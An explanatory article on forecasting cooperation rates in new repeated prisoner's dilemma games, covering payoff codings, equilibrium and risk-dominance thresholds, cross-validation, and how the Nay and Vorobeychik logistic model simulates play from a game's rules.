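# Predicting cooperation in new repeated games from models fitted to a few others

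## What does it mean to predict cooperation in a game not used for fitting?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Researchers in many disciplines use the game as the simplest model of a conflict between private interest and common benefit. For example, every household in a village would rather the others paid to maintain the water system, but if no one pays, the system breaks down.

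In laboratory experiments, people usually play the game several times with the same partner, and how much they cooperate depends heavily on the payoffs and the rules. Across the thirty versions that Nay and Vorobeychik (2016) gathered for *Predicting Human Cooperation*, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 10% to 78%. How much of that variation could someone predict knowing only a new version's rules and how people behaved in other versions?

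### The game and its repetition

Four payoffs define the game. The numbers in brackets are the example used throughout this section. They are points from an experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette ran with 266 New York University undergraduates, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011).

| A player's payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
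| Player cooperates | R, the reward (40) | S, the sucker's payoff (12) |
| Player defects | T, the temptation (50) | P, the punishment (25) |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. A player then earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does (T > R and P > S), but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect (R > P). For repeated play, researchers usually also require that R > (S+T)/2. Here that average is 31, which is less than R, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would earn less than two who always cooperated.

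Economists call the single simultaneous choice the stage game, and one play of it is a round. A match, which many papers call a "supergame", is a complete repeated game between the same two people. A session is one sitting of an experiment, in which each participant typically plays a series of matches with changing partners. The game structure is the full set of rules, including payoffs, length and timing.

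In many experiments, a computer randomly decides after each round whether the match continues. The continuation probability, written δ, is fixed, and the players know it. The expected length is 1/(1−δ) rounds, so δ = 3/4 gives four rounds on average. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's sessions with that value, matches averaged 4.42 rounds, and the longest lasted 23.

A random ending changes the players' incentives. If both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Cooperation in the round before then earns nothing later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the predicted result is no cooperation at all. Experiments have contradicted this prediction from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues play the game one hundred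 times in a row in early 1950, and the players did not settle into steady defection. Nay and Vorobeychik's collection includes a game of exactly ten rounds in which people cooperated in 57% of their choices.

### Why equilibrium theory gives no cooperation rate

With a random ending, the theory also fails because it is consistent with too many outcomes. A strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan for what to do after any history of play, and three are common in this literature. *Always Defect* defects in every round. *Grim* cooperates until someone defects, then defects for the rest of the match. *Tit for Tat* starts by cooperating, then copies the other player's previous move. Real players behave roughly like this. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that Always Defect and Tit for Tat alone account for 80% of the data from matches late in their sessions.

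A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone. With the payoffs in the table and δ = 3/4, a player who always cooperates against Grim earns 40 points a round for an expected four rounds, or 160. A player who defects at once earns 50 in the first round and 25 in each of an expected three later rounds, or 125. Defecting later does not help, because the same comparison applies in every round. Grim against Grim is therefore an equilibrium, and both players cooperate in every round.

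If the other player uses Always Defect, defecting throughout earns 25 × 4 = 100. Cooperating in the first round and defecting afterwards earns 12 + 75 = 87. So both players using Always Defect is also an equilibrium.

In symbols, cooperating against Grim is at least as good as defecting if R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), or δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). With R = 40 the threshold is 0.40. Dal Bó and Fréchette also ran the game with R = 32, where it is 0.72, and with R = 48, where it is 0.08. Since δ = 3/4 exceeds all three thresholds, full cooperation and full defection are both equilibria in each game. Many other outcomes are possible too, by a general result known as the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, every feasible division of payoffs can arise in some equilibrium, as long as it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone.

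Over all matches and rounds of the three games, people cooperated 20% of the time with R = 32, 59% with R = 40 and 76% with R = 48. Part of the reason for these differences is that players do not know which strategy their partner will use. If the choice is between Grim and Always Defect, Grim has the higher expected payoff when the chance of meeting another Grim player exceeds 0.81 with R = 32, but only 0.27 with R = 40. Equilibrium theory takes the partner's strategy as given, so it does not account for this uncertainty. Its condition for cooperation even omits the sucker's payoff, which a player gets by cooperating when the partner defects.

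The theory has some predictive value. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* and found that by the seventh match, 49% of participants opened with cooperation where it could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it could not. But to predict the cooperation rate in a particular game, a forecaster needs data on how people play.

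### Fitting, overfitting and cross-validation

A model of choice has parameters, which are numbers that the theory leaves open, such as how strongly a higher R raises the chance of cooperating. Fitting means choosing the values that bring the model's output closest to data already collected. Close agreement after fitting is weak evidence for the model, because the researcher chose the values to produce it. In *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, Busemeyer and Wang (2000) call predictions a priori if the researcher estimates the parameters from past experiments and applies them to a new design, and post hoc if the estimates come from the same experiment that the model describes. The calibration games supply the data for the estimates, and the held-out games are used only to score the predictions.

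Games used for testing are kept separate from those used for fitting because a model can overfit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four games differ only in R, in equal steps, and that the true cooperation rates are 30, 40, 50 and 60%. Each experiment has a limited number of participants, so the measured rates are 33, 37, 53 and 57%. A cubic curve has four free parameters and passes exactly through all four measurements. A straight line has two and misses some of them by almost four points. For a fifth game one step further on, where the true rate is 70%, the line predicts 67% and the cubic predicts 25%. The cubic does worse because it fitted the sampling error in the four measurements as well as the trend, and that error did not carry over to the fifth game. Busemeyer and Wang also warn that when data are few and noisy, a crude straight line may fit about as well as a model built on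 sound principles, so success on a small test does not show that the line is the right model.

A single held-out game could flatter a model by chance, and researchers therefore rotate. In K-fold cross-validation, as Liang (2025) describes it in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, the analyst splits the data into K parts, or folds, fits the model to all but one, scores it on the one left out, repeats this until every part has had its turn, and averages the errors. Dal Bó and Fréchette's three games at δ = 3/4 are enough to try it by hand:

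| Held-out game | Line through the other two games | Average of the other two games | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32 | 41% | 68% | 20% |
| R = 40 | 48% | 48% | 59% |
| R = 48 | 97% | 39% | 76% |

Prediction error is usually summarized by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss. The line's RMSE is 18 percentage points on games not used to fit it. Its error on the two calibration games is always zero, because a line can always pass through two points, so that error doesn't show how well the line predicts other games. The plain average of the other games is a baseline, a simple forecast that any model should beat. Its RMSE is 35 points, so even the line's crude use of the payoffs cuts the error by about half.

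### New people, new games and games outside the range

In that exercise, the held-out game lay between the other two once and outside their range twice, and the prediction error was twice as large when it lay outside. A straight line fitted to two of three evenly spaced games always produces this ratio, so the ratio is not evidence about how people behave. What a test can show depends on where the held-out data lie relative to the calibration data.

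In the least novel test, a researcher fits a model to some sessions of a game and predicts how new people will play in other sessions with identical rules. This guards against overfitting in small samples, but Busemeyer and Wang point out that it tests almost nothing in large ones, because both halves of the data converge on the same averages and a model that fits one half will fit the other. *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (2016), which also deals with human play in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. Such a split tests predictions for new games only if it reserves whole games for testing.

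Predicting cooperation in a new game within the range already seen is harder than predicting it in new sessions of a game used for fitting. The model has to interpolate, as when it uses games with R at 32 and 48 to forecast cooperation at 40. A new game outside the range requires extrapolation, and the calibration data cannot show whether a trend will change there. Nay and Vorobeychik held out one whole game at a time, which tests prediction on new games, though mostly on games within the range that the others cover. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder first held out sessions. The 161 sessions covered only 28 sets of parameters, so a held-out session would often have had the same parameters as one in the calibration data. They then held out whole ranges of games, for example using games where cooperation can be an equilibrium to forecast play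 in games where it cannot.

Liang also distinguishes "out-of-sample" testing, which uses fresh data from the same distribution, from "out-of-domain" testing, which uses data from a different one. The type of test can change which model predicts best. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) studied predictions of the sure sum that a person values as highly as a given lottery. Flexible machine-learning algorithms beat standard economic models when the training and test data came from the same domain, but the economic models did better when the test data came from a new domain. Lotteries are not repeated games, but the result is reason enough to check which type of test any accuracy figure comes from.

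### What the forecaster knows, and the scale of the forecast

Two tests on the same held-out game can differ greatly in difficulty. In next-choice prediction, the forecaster sees what both players did in the previous round and predicts what one of them does now. The parameters come from other games, but the history comes from the held-out game itself, and it strongly predicts the next choice. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data, people cooperated 97% of the time after mutual cooperation and 5% of the time after mutual defection. High accuracy on next choices is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because someone who forecast cooperation after mutual cooperation and defection after everything else would have been right about 90% of the time in rounds after the first, without looking at payoffs or fitting anything.

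A forecaster predicting from the rules alone knows the payoffs, the continuation probability and the other rules, but has no data on behaviour in the experiment. The model must simulate the first round, use those simulated choices as the history for the second, and so on to the end. Since people tend to go on as they began, an error in predicting the first round carries through the rest of the match. Someone designing an experiment that nobody has run yet faces this version of the problem, and it is the one that matters most here.

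Forecasts also differ in scale. From finest to coarsest, the target can be a single choice by one person, the time path (the cooperation rate in each successive round or match), or the average over the whole game. Even a perfect model often gets single choices wrong. If a player's true chance of cooperating is 0.6, the best possible prediction is wrong 40% of the time. The average is steadier because chance differences between individuals largely cancel, but it can hide mistakes. If cooperation falls from 80% to 60%, 40% and 20% over four rounds, a model that forecasts a constant 50% gets the average exactly right but misses the decline. Nay and Vorobeychik scored their model at all three scales, giving it the actual history of play to predict single choices but only the game's rules to predict time paths and averages.

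## Where do the data come from, and how is a game described in numbers?

A single laboratory experiment usually compares only a few versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fitting a model to some games and testing it on others requires more versions, so researchers pool experiments from different laboratories. They must then describe every game with the same few numbers, whatever payoffs and rules the original experiment used.

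### Thirty games from eight papers

Nay and Vorobeychik combined data from eight papers published between 1993 and 2012. In all the experiments, people played anonymously for real money and knew the rules. The data contain 168,386 choices, including 32,614 first-round choices. Matches lasted five rounds on average, and the longest lasted 38.

Eight of the thirty game structures come from Dal Bó (2005), *Replication data for: Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, more than from any other paper. That experiment ended games at random to imitate infinitely repeated games, and included games of fixed length as controls. The other seven papers are by Andreoni and Miller; Bereby-Meyer and Roth; Duffy and Ochs; Kunreuther and colleagues; Dal Bó and Fréchette; Friedman and Oprea; and Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber.

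| Paper | Year | Games | What the games were | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller | 1993 | 1 | Ten rounds | 43% |
| Dal Bó | 2005 | 8 | Two payoff tables, fixed or random ending, two or four rounds (exactly or on average) | 12–36% |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 2006 | 2 | Ten rounds, with certain or random payoffs | 60% and 35% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 2009 | 1 | Random ending, ten rounds on average | 56% |
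| Kunreuther and colleagues | 2009 | 2 | Ten rounds, payoffs presented as losses, certain or random | 57% and 31% |
| Dal Bó and Fréchette | 2011 | 6 | Three values of R, each with δ = 1/2 and δ = 3/4 | 10–76% |
| Friedman and Oprea | 2012 | 4 | Four payoff tables, eight steps per match | 27–62% |
| Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber | 2012 | 6 | Four payoff tables, three levels of noise | 34–78% |

Some of these games differ from each other in a single rule. Bereby-Meyer and Roth, and Kunreuther and colleagues, compared fixed payoffs with partly random ones that had the same average. Cooperation was 25 points lower with random payoffs in one experiment and 26 points lower in the other. In the experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, a computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. Players saw only the resulting moves, so they could not tell whether a partner who defected had meant to.

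Nay and Vorobeychik used only some of the data from the eight papers. They dropped games played only once, games against a computer, and games in which Duffy and Ochs matched opponents at random, leaving only repeated play between the same two people. They also dropped the games with partial information from Kunreuther and colleagues. Friedman and Oprea mainly studied play in continuous time, where players can change their move at any moment. Nay and Vorobeychik kept only the sessions from that paper that divided each match into eight steps, because these resemble an ordinary repeated game.

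### A larger collection of games with random endings

For their survey, published in final form in 2018, Dal Bó and Fréchette built a collection with stricter entry rules. The stage game had to be a prisoner's dilemma that stayed the same throughout the match. Players had to see each other's past moves without error, and pairs had to stay together until the match ended. The game had to be either one-shot or of random length, with a constant continuation probability. The data had to be available, and the paper had to have appeared before 2014 unless Dal Bó or Fréchette had written it.

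The survey data contain 157,170 choices by 2,415 people across 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. When participants in an experiment played several different games, Dal Bó and Fréchette used only the first, so that experience with one game could not affect behaviour in another. Nay and Vorobeychik don't describe such a restriction, so some people may appear in more than one of their thirty structures.

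Only 12 of the 30 structures combine a random ending with deterministic payoffs and no noise. The survey's inclusion rules would exclude the other 18. Nay and Vorobeychik's data therefore cover more kinds of game, while the survey's data cover one kind more densely.

Papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote supply 67% of the choices in their survey. In their *Robustness Tables*, they repeated the analysis without those papers, which left 16 of the 32 combinations and 653 people. Most of the main results held, but only six combinations and 270 people remained for the fifteenth match, too few to say much about experienced players in other researchers' laboratories.

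Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder dropped the one-shot games from this collection, which left 103 sessions, and added 58 sessions from four papers published in 2019 and 2020. The resulting data set has 161 sessions from 17 papers, with 2,612 participants and 232,298 choices. The continuation probability ranges from 0.125 to 0.95 but is almost always at least 0.5. In the median session, matches lasted 6.7 rounds on average.

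### Nay and Vorobeychik's variables

Nay and Vorobeychik reduce the four payoffs to two ratios and add five variables for the other rules.

| Variable | Meaning | Values in the thirty games |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | (R−P)/(T−S) | 0.11 to 0.61 |
| r2 | (R−S)/(T−S) | 0.53 to 0.95 |
| δ | Continuation probability, or an equivalent for a fixed length | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 or 0.9 |
| error | Chance that a player's choice is reversed | 0, 0.0625 or 0.125 |
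| risk | 1 if payoffs are partly random, otherwise 0 | 1 in two games |
| infinite | 1 if the ending is random, otherwise 0 | 1 in 17 games |
| continuous | 1 for the continuous-time experiment, otherwise 0 | 1 in four games |

The numerator of r1 is what each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting. The numerator of r2 is what a cooperator gains when the partner cooperates instead of defecting. Both ratios divide by T−S, the difference between the best and worst payoffs, so they don't depend on whether an experiment paid in points, cents or dollars. In any prisoner's dilemma, r2 is larger than r1 because P is larger than S. The usual extra condition for repeated play, R > (S+T)/2, means that r2 is above one half.

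Nay and Vorobeychik set the *continuous* variable to 1 for all four of Friedman and Oprea's games, although the sessions they kept from that paper proceeded in eight separate steps. In practice, the variable only distinguishes that paper's data from the rest. The *error* variable also varies in only one paper.

No single variable comes close to determining cooperation. Thirteen of the thirty games have r1 = 0.33, for example, and cooperation in those games ranges from 12% to 57%.

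### The economists' coding

Economists usually subtract P from every payoff and divide by R−P. Mutual defection is then worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, which leaves two numbers to describe the payoffs:

- g = (T−R)/(R−P), the extra gain from defecting when the partner cooperates
- ℓ = (P−S)/(R−P), the loss from cooperating when the partner defects

With the payoffs from the previous section (T = 50, R = 40, P = 25, S = 12), g is 10/15 = 0.67 and ℓ is 13/15 = 0.87.

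This rescaling assumes that people respond to the relative sizes of the payoffs, not the units. Dal Bó and Fréchette tested the assumption by adding each experiment's original scale to their regressions and found no significant effect on first-round cooperation in the first, seventh or fifteenth match. They also cite an experiment by Kagel and Schley in which stating payoffs in cents instead of dollars made no difference.

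In this notation, the lowest continuation probability at which cooperation can be an equilibrium is g/(1+g), which does not depend on ℓ. In the example, it is 0.67/1.67 = 0.40, as before.

A second threshold allows for uncertainty about the partner. Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to use Grim or Always Defect, and is choosing between the same two strategies. The payoffs over a whole match, in the rescaled units, are:

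| Player's strategy | Partner uses Grim | Partner uses Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 1/(1−δ) | −ℓ |
| Always Defect | 1+g | 0 |

Since the two kinds of partner are equally likely, Grim and Always Defect are equally good when their rows have the same sum:

1/(1−δ) − ℓ = 1 + g

The left side contains the expected length of the match, 1/(1−δ), so the condition is that the expected length equals 1+g+ℓ. Solving for δ gives a threshold of (g+ℓ)/(1+g+ℓ). The measure called ΔRD is the actual continuation probability minus this threshold:

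ΔRD = δ − (g+ℓ)/(1+g+ℓ)

RD stands for risk dominance. A strategy is risk dominant if it is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to use either of the two strategies. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder take the measure from a 2011 paper by Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo. The even split serves only as a fixed point for measuring how well cooperation withstands doubt about the partner, and they stress that it is not meant to be realistic.

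### Why the two codings are equivalent

The distance from the best payoff to the worst is the sum of three steps:

T−S = (T−R) + (R−P) + (P−S)

Dividing both sides by R−P gives (T−S)/(R−P) = g + 1 + ℓ. The left side is 1/r1, so

r1 = 1/(1+g+ℓ)

In the same way, R−S = (R−P) + (P−S), which gives

r2 = (1+ℓ)/(1+g+ℓ)

The conversion also works in reverse, with g = (1−r2)/r1 and ℓ = r2/r1 − 1, so the two codings contain the same information about payoffs.

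The risk-dominance threshold (g+ℓ)/(1+g+ℓ) is equal to 1−r1, and therefore

ΔRD = δ + r1 − 1

Nay and Vorobeychik do not use ΔRD, but their model includes δ and r1, the only values needed to calculate it. ΔRD is positive when the expected number of rounds is greater than 1/r1.

In the example, r1 = 15/38 = 0.39 and r2 = 28/38 = 0.74. For ΔRD to be positive, matches must last more than 1/r1 = 2.53 rounds on average. They average four rounds at δ = 3/4, where ΔRD is 0.14, and two rounds at δ = 1/2, where ΔRD is −0.11.

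Calculating in the original points gives the same signs. At δ = 3/4, the match payoffs worked out earlier average 123.5 for Grim and 112.5 for Always Defect against the two kinds of partner, so Grim is better. At δ = 1/2, the averages are 58.5 for Grim and 62.5 for Always Defect, so Always Defect is better. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, people cooperated in 59% of choices at δ = 3/4 and 18% at δ = 1/2.

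The same calculation for all six of their games, in order of ΔRD, gives:

| R | δ | r1 | r2 | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? | ΔRD | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | 0.18 | 0.53 | No | −0.32 | 10% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 0.39 | 0.74 | Yes | −0.11 | 18% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | Yes | −0.07 | 20% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 0.61 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.11 | 35% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 0.39 | 0.74 | Yes | 0.14 | 59% |
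| 48 | 3/4 | 0.61 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.36 | 76% |

Each increase in ΔRD comes with more cooperation. The distance above the equilibrium threshold predicts cooperation less well. It is higher for the game with R = 48 and δ = 1/2 (0.42) than for the game with R = 40 and δ = 3/4 (0.35), although people cooperated far more in the second game. But ΔRD does not determine the cooperation rate either, since these two games have nearly the same ΔRD and their cooperation rates differ by 24 percentage points.

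Because ΔRD combines the payoffs into a single number, it also loses some information. Dal Bó used two payoff tables with the same r1, and so the same ΔRD at any given δ, but g was 1.17 in the first and 0.83 in the second. At δ = 1/2, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only in the second. With a random ending, people cooperated 23% of the time in the first and 31% in the second. At δ = 3/4, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in both, and the rates were 35% and 36%. The tables also differ in r2 (0.61 in the first and 0.72 in the second), so adding r2 to a model that has only r1 makes it possible to distinguish them.

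### What a fixed length conceals

Thirteen of the thirty games last a fixed number of rounds, so they have no continuation probability δ. Nay and Vorobeychik assign each of them the δ that would give a game with a random ending the same expected length. For a match of H rounds, they set 1/(1−δ) = H, which gives δ = 1 − 1/H. So δ is 0.9 for ten rounds, 0.875 for eight, 0.75 for four and 0.5 for two.

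There is some justification for this in the way people open a match. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, pooled data on 340 people from five earlier experiments with fixed lengths, and then ran an experiment of their own. They calculated how likely a partner must be to use Grim, rather than Always Defect, for Grim to pay as well as Always Defect. For a game of H rounds, the answer is

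ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

The formula for a game with a random ending replaces H with 1/(1−δ), the average number of rounds. For a player who considers only these two strategies, a game of exactly ten rounds is therefore equivalent to one that lasts ten rounds on average.

Embrey and colleagues compared an eight-round game with payoffs unfavourable to cooperation with a four-round game that had more favourable payoffs. The formula gives about 0.4 for both. First-round cooperation stayed mostly between 40% and 60% in each game and did not differ significantly between them.

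The equivalence fails later in the match because a constant δ of 0.875 doesn't reflect the approaching end of a fixed-length game. The expected number of remaining rounds stays the same after every round if the ending is random, but falls to zero if the length is fixed. In a fixed-length game, a player facing Grim does best by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. In the eight-round games that Embrey and colleagues ran, cooperation broke down after about six rounds in early matches, and after four or five once people had more experience.

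The *infinite* variable records whether there is a known last round, which has a large effect on cooperation. Dal Bó's games include four pairs with the same payoffs and coded δ, in which one game has a fixed length and the other a random ending. Cooperation was 11 to 18 points lower in the fixed-length games. The equilibrium threshold also does not apply to games of fixed length. Andreoni and Miller's ten-round game has a coded δ of 0.9, but standard theory predicts defection in every round.

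### The missing variable: experience

None of these variables records how many matches the participants have already played, although cooperation can change greatly over a session. In the first match of Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment with R = 40, people cooperated less when the expected game was longer (26% of the time at δ = 3/4, compared with 40% at δ = 1/2). Over all matches, the longer game had more cooperation, with 59% at δ = 3/4 and 18% at δ = 1/2.

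Experiments also differ in how many matches people played. Participants in that study played between 23 and 77, whereas those in the Dal Bó games in the survey played about seven to ten. Nay and Vorobeychik average cooperation rates over all the matches in each game, so part of the difference in cooperation between two of their games may come from how much practice people had. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's forecasts account for the number and length of matches.

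### How cooperation varies with the thresholds

The 161 sessions show how much each threshold matters. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder divided them into three groups:

| Type of game | Sessions | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 20 | 10.5% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium, but ΔRD is negative | 28 | 18.6% |
| ΔRD is positive | 113 | 53.6% |

Average cooperation is only eight percentage points higher in games where cooperation is a possible equilibrium but ΔRD is negative than in games where it is not a possible equilibrium. It is another 35 points higher in games with positive ΔRD. These averages combine games from different laboratories, and they do not mean that cooperation jumps when ΔRD passes zero. In the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette, two games with δ = 7/8 had a ΔRD of 0.075. By the seventh match, 30% of people opened with cooperation in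 one of them and 35% in the other. In a third game with the same δ but a ΔRD of 0.475, 86% opened with cooperation.

Other measures of uncertainty about the partner may work as well as ΔRD. Dal Bó and Fréchette prefer the break-even chance of meeting a Grim player, on theoretical grounds. In their data, its correlation with ΔRD was −0.92 by the seventh match, too strong for them to establish which measure predicts cooperation better. When Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder replaced ΔRD with a version of this measure, their forecasts became slightly less accurate.

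In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the number of players while holding the equilibrium threshold constant. Cooperation fell as groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. Neither coding has a variable for the number of players, so a model built on the two-player data could not have predicted that decline.

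Within a match, the payoffs and continuation probability matter most for cooperation in the first round. In their online appendix, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder split their data at ΔRD = 0.13. People cooperated in 32% of first rounds below that value and 70% above it. After a round of mutual cooperation or mutual defection, the two groups' cooperation rates differed by less than four percentage points.

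## How does the Nay and Vorobeychik model produce a forecast for a new game?

Nay and Vorobeychik use two equations. The first gives the chance that a player cooperates in round 1, when the player knows only the rules. The second gives the chance in each later round, when the player has also seen what both players did in the previous round. To forecast a new game, they simulate players who choose according to these equations and count how often the players cooperate.

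### The two equations

Both equations are logistic regressions. A logistic regression multiplies each variable by a coefficient, adds up the results to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The probability stays between 0% and 100%, and a given change in the score changes it most when it is near 50%.

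For the first round, the score is

z = a₀ + a₁r1 + a₂r2 + a₃risk + a₄error + a₅δ + a₆(r1×δ) + a₇(r2×δ) + a₈infinite + a₉continuous

The variables are the same seven as in the previous section: two payoff ratios, the continuation probability or its equivalent, and four variables for random payoffs, noise, a random ending and the continuous-time experiment.

For later rounds, the score has the same terms, with new coefficients b₀ to b₉, and five more:

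b₁₀(δ×infinite) + b₁₁own + b₁₂other + b₁₃(error×other) + b₁₄t

Here *own* is 1 if the player cooperated in the previous round and 0 if not, *other* is the same for the partner, and t is the round number. The first equation has 10 coefficients and the second has 15, including the constants a₀ and b₀. Nay and Vorobeychik estimate the two equations separately, so a payoff ratio can affect the opening move differently from later moves.

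The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions, which let the effect of one variable depend on the value of another. Nay and Vorobeychik expected payoffs to matter differently in short and long games, so both equations include r1×δ and r2×δ. This is reasonable given Dal Bó and Fréchette's six games, where the logistic score for cooperation rises between R = 32 and R = 48 by 1.6 at δ = 1/2 and by 2.5 at δ = 3/4. A single coefficient for the payoffs could not fit both increases.

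Only the second equation includes the δ×infinite term, because once a fixed-length game has begun, its coded δ no longer describes the rounds that remain.

The error×other term allows for doubt about the partner's intentions. Suppose a partner means to cooperate 80% of the time and the computer reverses one choice in eight. Then 27.5% of the partner's visible moves are defections, and 36% of those are accidents. A player therefore has less reason to react to a defection than in a game without noise.

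The round number t has the same coefficient in every game, whether or not the players know when the match will end, and there is no variable for the number of rounds left. The second equation can therefore produce less cooperation throughout a fixed-length game, or a gradual decline, but not a sudden collapse just before the end.

### Fitting the coefficients

Nay and Vorobeychik estimate the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose seven out of ten players cooperate. If each had a 50% chance of cooperating, the probability of that exact set of choices would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0010. With a 70% chance, it would be 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022, the highest value possible. A computer estimates all the coefficients together in the same way, using all the observed choices.

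The first equation gives one probability per game, because all players in a game have the same values for the game variables. The 32,614 first-round choices therefore provide only thirty cooperation rates to fit, and when one game is held out, 29 remain to estimate ten coefficients. Some coefficients depend on very few games. Only two of the thirty games have random payoffs, so when one of them is held out, the *risk* coefficient depends entirely on the other.

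Ordinary maximum likelihood counts every choice equally, so games with more choices have more influence on the coefficients. Nay (2016) released *eat*, a software package for building models of this kind. Its function *cv_abm* can reduce this imbalance by drawing equal numbers of choices from each group, but the option is off by default.

For later rounds, maximum likelihood finds the coefficients that best predict each choice given the actual previous moves. These coefficients may not give the most accurate time paths in a simulation. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder instead fit their model by choosing the parameters whose simulated time paths come closest to the observed ones.

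### From the rules to a simulated experiment

The forecast for a held-out game takes six steps:

1. Estimate both equations from the choices in the other 29 games.
2. Put the new game's variables into the first equation. Every simulated player gets the same probability of cooperating, say 60%.
3. Group the players into pairs and draw each player's first move at random with that probability.
4. For each pair, put the two moves, the game variables and t = 2 into the second equation. If one player cooperated and the other defected, their probabilities for round 2 may differ. Draw the second moves.
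5. Use the second moves to calculate the probabilities for round 3, and continue in the same way to the last round of the forecast.
6. Run the simulation many times. The share of players who cooperate in each round is the predicted time path, and the average of the simulated choices is the predicted cooperation rate.

Nay and Vorobeychik repeat these steps for each of the thirty games.

Repeating the simulation in step 6 averages out most of the chance variation in the draws. With 1,000 simulated pairs and a 50% probability of cooperating, the first-round cooperation rate typically differs from 50% by about one percentage point. More runs reduce this error, but they cannot correct a wrong probability from the first equation.

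To test next-choice prediction, Nay and Vorobeychik use the same two equations but skip the simulation. For each choice after the first round, they put both players' actual previous moves into the second equation. If the model wrongly predicts that a player will defect in round 2, the forecast for round 3 still uses the player's actual round 2 move.

### Why an error in the first round persists

We can work through a forecast by hand using Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's pooled data. The table shows how often people cooperated after each combination of moves in the previous round.

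| Player's last move | Partner's last move | Cooperation in the next round | Number of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 96.6% | 59,436 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 30.6% | 16,704 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 33.2% | 16,704 |
| Defect | Defect | 5.2% | 74,624 |

Suppose half the players cooperate in round 1. Neither player has seen the other move, so the two choices are independent and each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. Expected cooperation in round 2 is the average of the four rates:

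0.25 × (96.6 + 30.6 + 33.2 + 5.2) = 41.4%

If 80% cooperate in round 1, both players cooperate in 64% of pairs, both defect in 4%, and each of the two mixed combinations has a probability of 16%:

0.64 × 96.6 + 0.16 × (30.6 + 33.2) + 0.04 × 5.2 = 72.2%

If 20% cooperate in round 1, the same calculation gives 17.4%.

From round 2 on, the two players' moves are no longer independent, because both have reacted to the same history. After a 50% start, both players cooperate in 28% of pairs in round 2. Treating their moves as independent would give only 17%, and would lead to a forecast of 34% cooperation in round 3 instead of 38%. This is why the simulation has to follow pairs, not just the average. Following the pairs for five rounds gives:

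| Round | 80% start | 50% start | 20% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 72% | 41% | 17% |
| 3 | 68% | 38% | 17% |
| 4 | 64% | 37% | 18% |
| 5 | 62% | 36% | 19% |

Now suppose the true first-round rate is 80% but the first equation gives 50%, while the rates for later behaviour are exactly right. The forecast is 30 points too low in round 1, still 26 points too low in round 5, and 29 points too low on average over the five rounds. Next-choice prediction would use the real first moves and correctly give 72% for round 2.

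The error lasts because most pairs repeat what they did. A pair that has just cooperated has a 93% chance (0.966²) of doing so again, and a pair that has just defected has a 90% chance of defecting again. Only mixed pairs are likely to change, and they end up in mutual defection far more often than in mutual cooperation. At these rates, the effect of the first round takes about nine rounds to halve, but the matches in Nay and Vorobeychik's data last five rounds on average.

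Real matches also depend heavily on how they start. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found that the outcome of the first round alone predicts cooperation in a match relatively well. Adding the payoffs, δ and ΔRD raised the share of variation explained by less than one percentage point.

The hand calculation uses the same four rates for every game, whereas Nay and Vorobeychik's second equation lets later behaviour vary with the rules. They tested the effect of the first round by fixing everyone's opening move in the model. With the game variables at their average values, predicted cooperation in the later rounds was 18% if nobody cooperated at first and 68% if everyone did. Favourable rules could partly offset a bad start. Predicted cooperation was 43% after universal defection in a game chosen to favour cooperation, compared with 35% after universal cooperation in a game chosen to discourage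 it.

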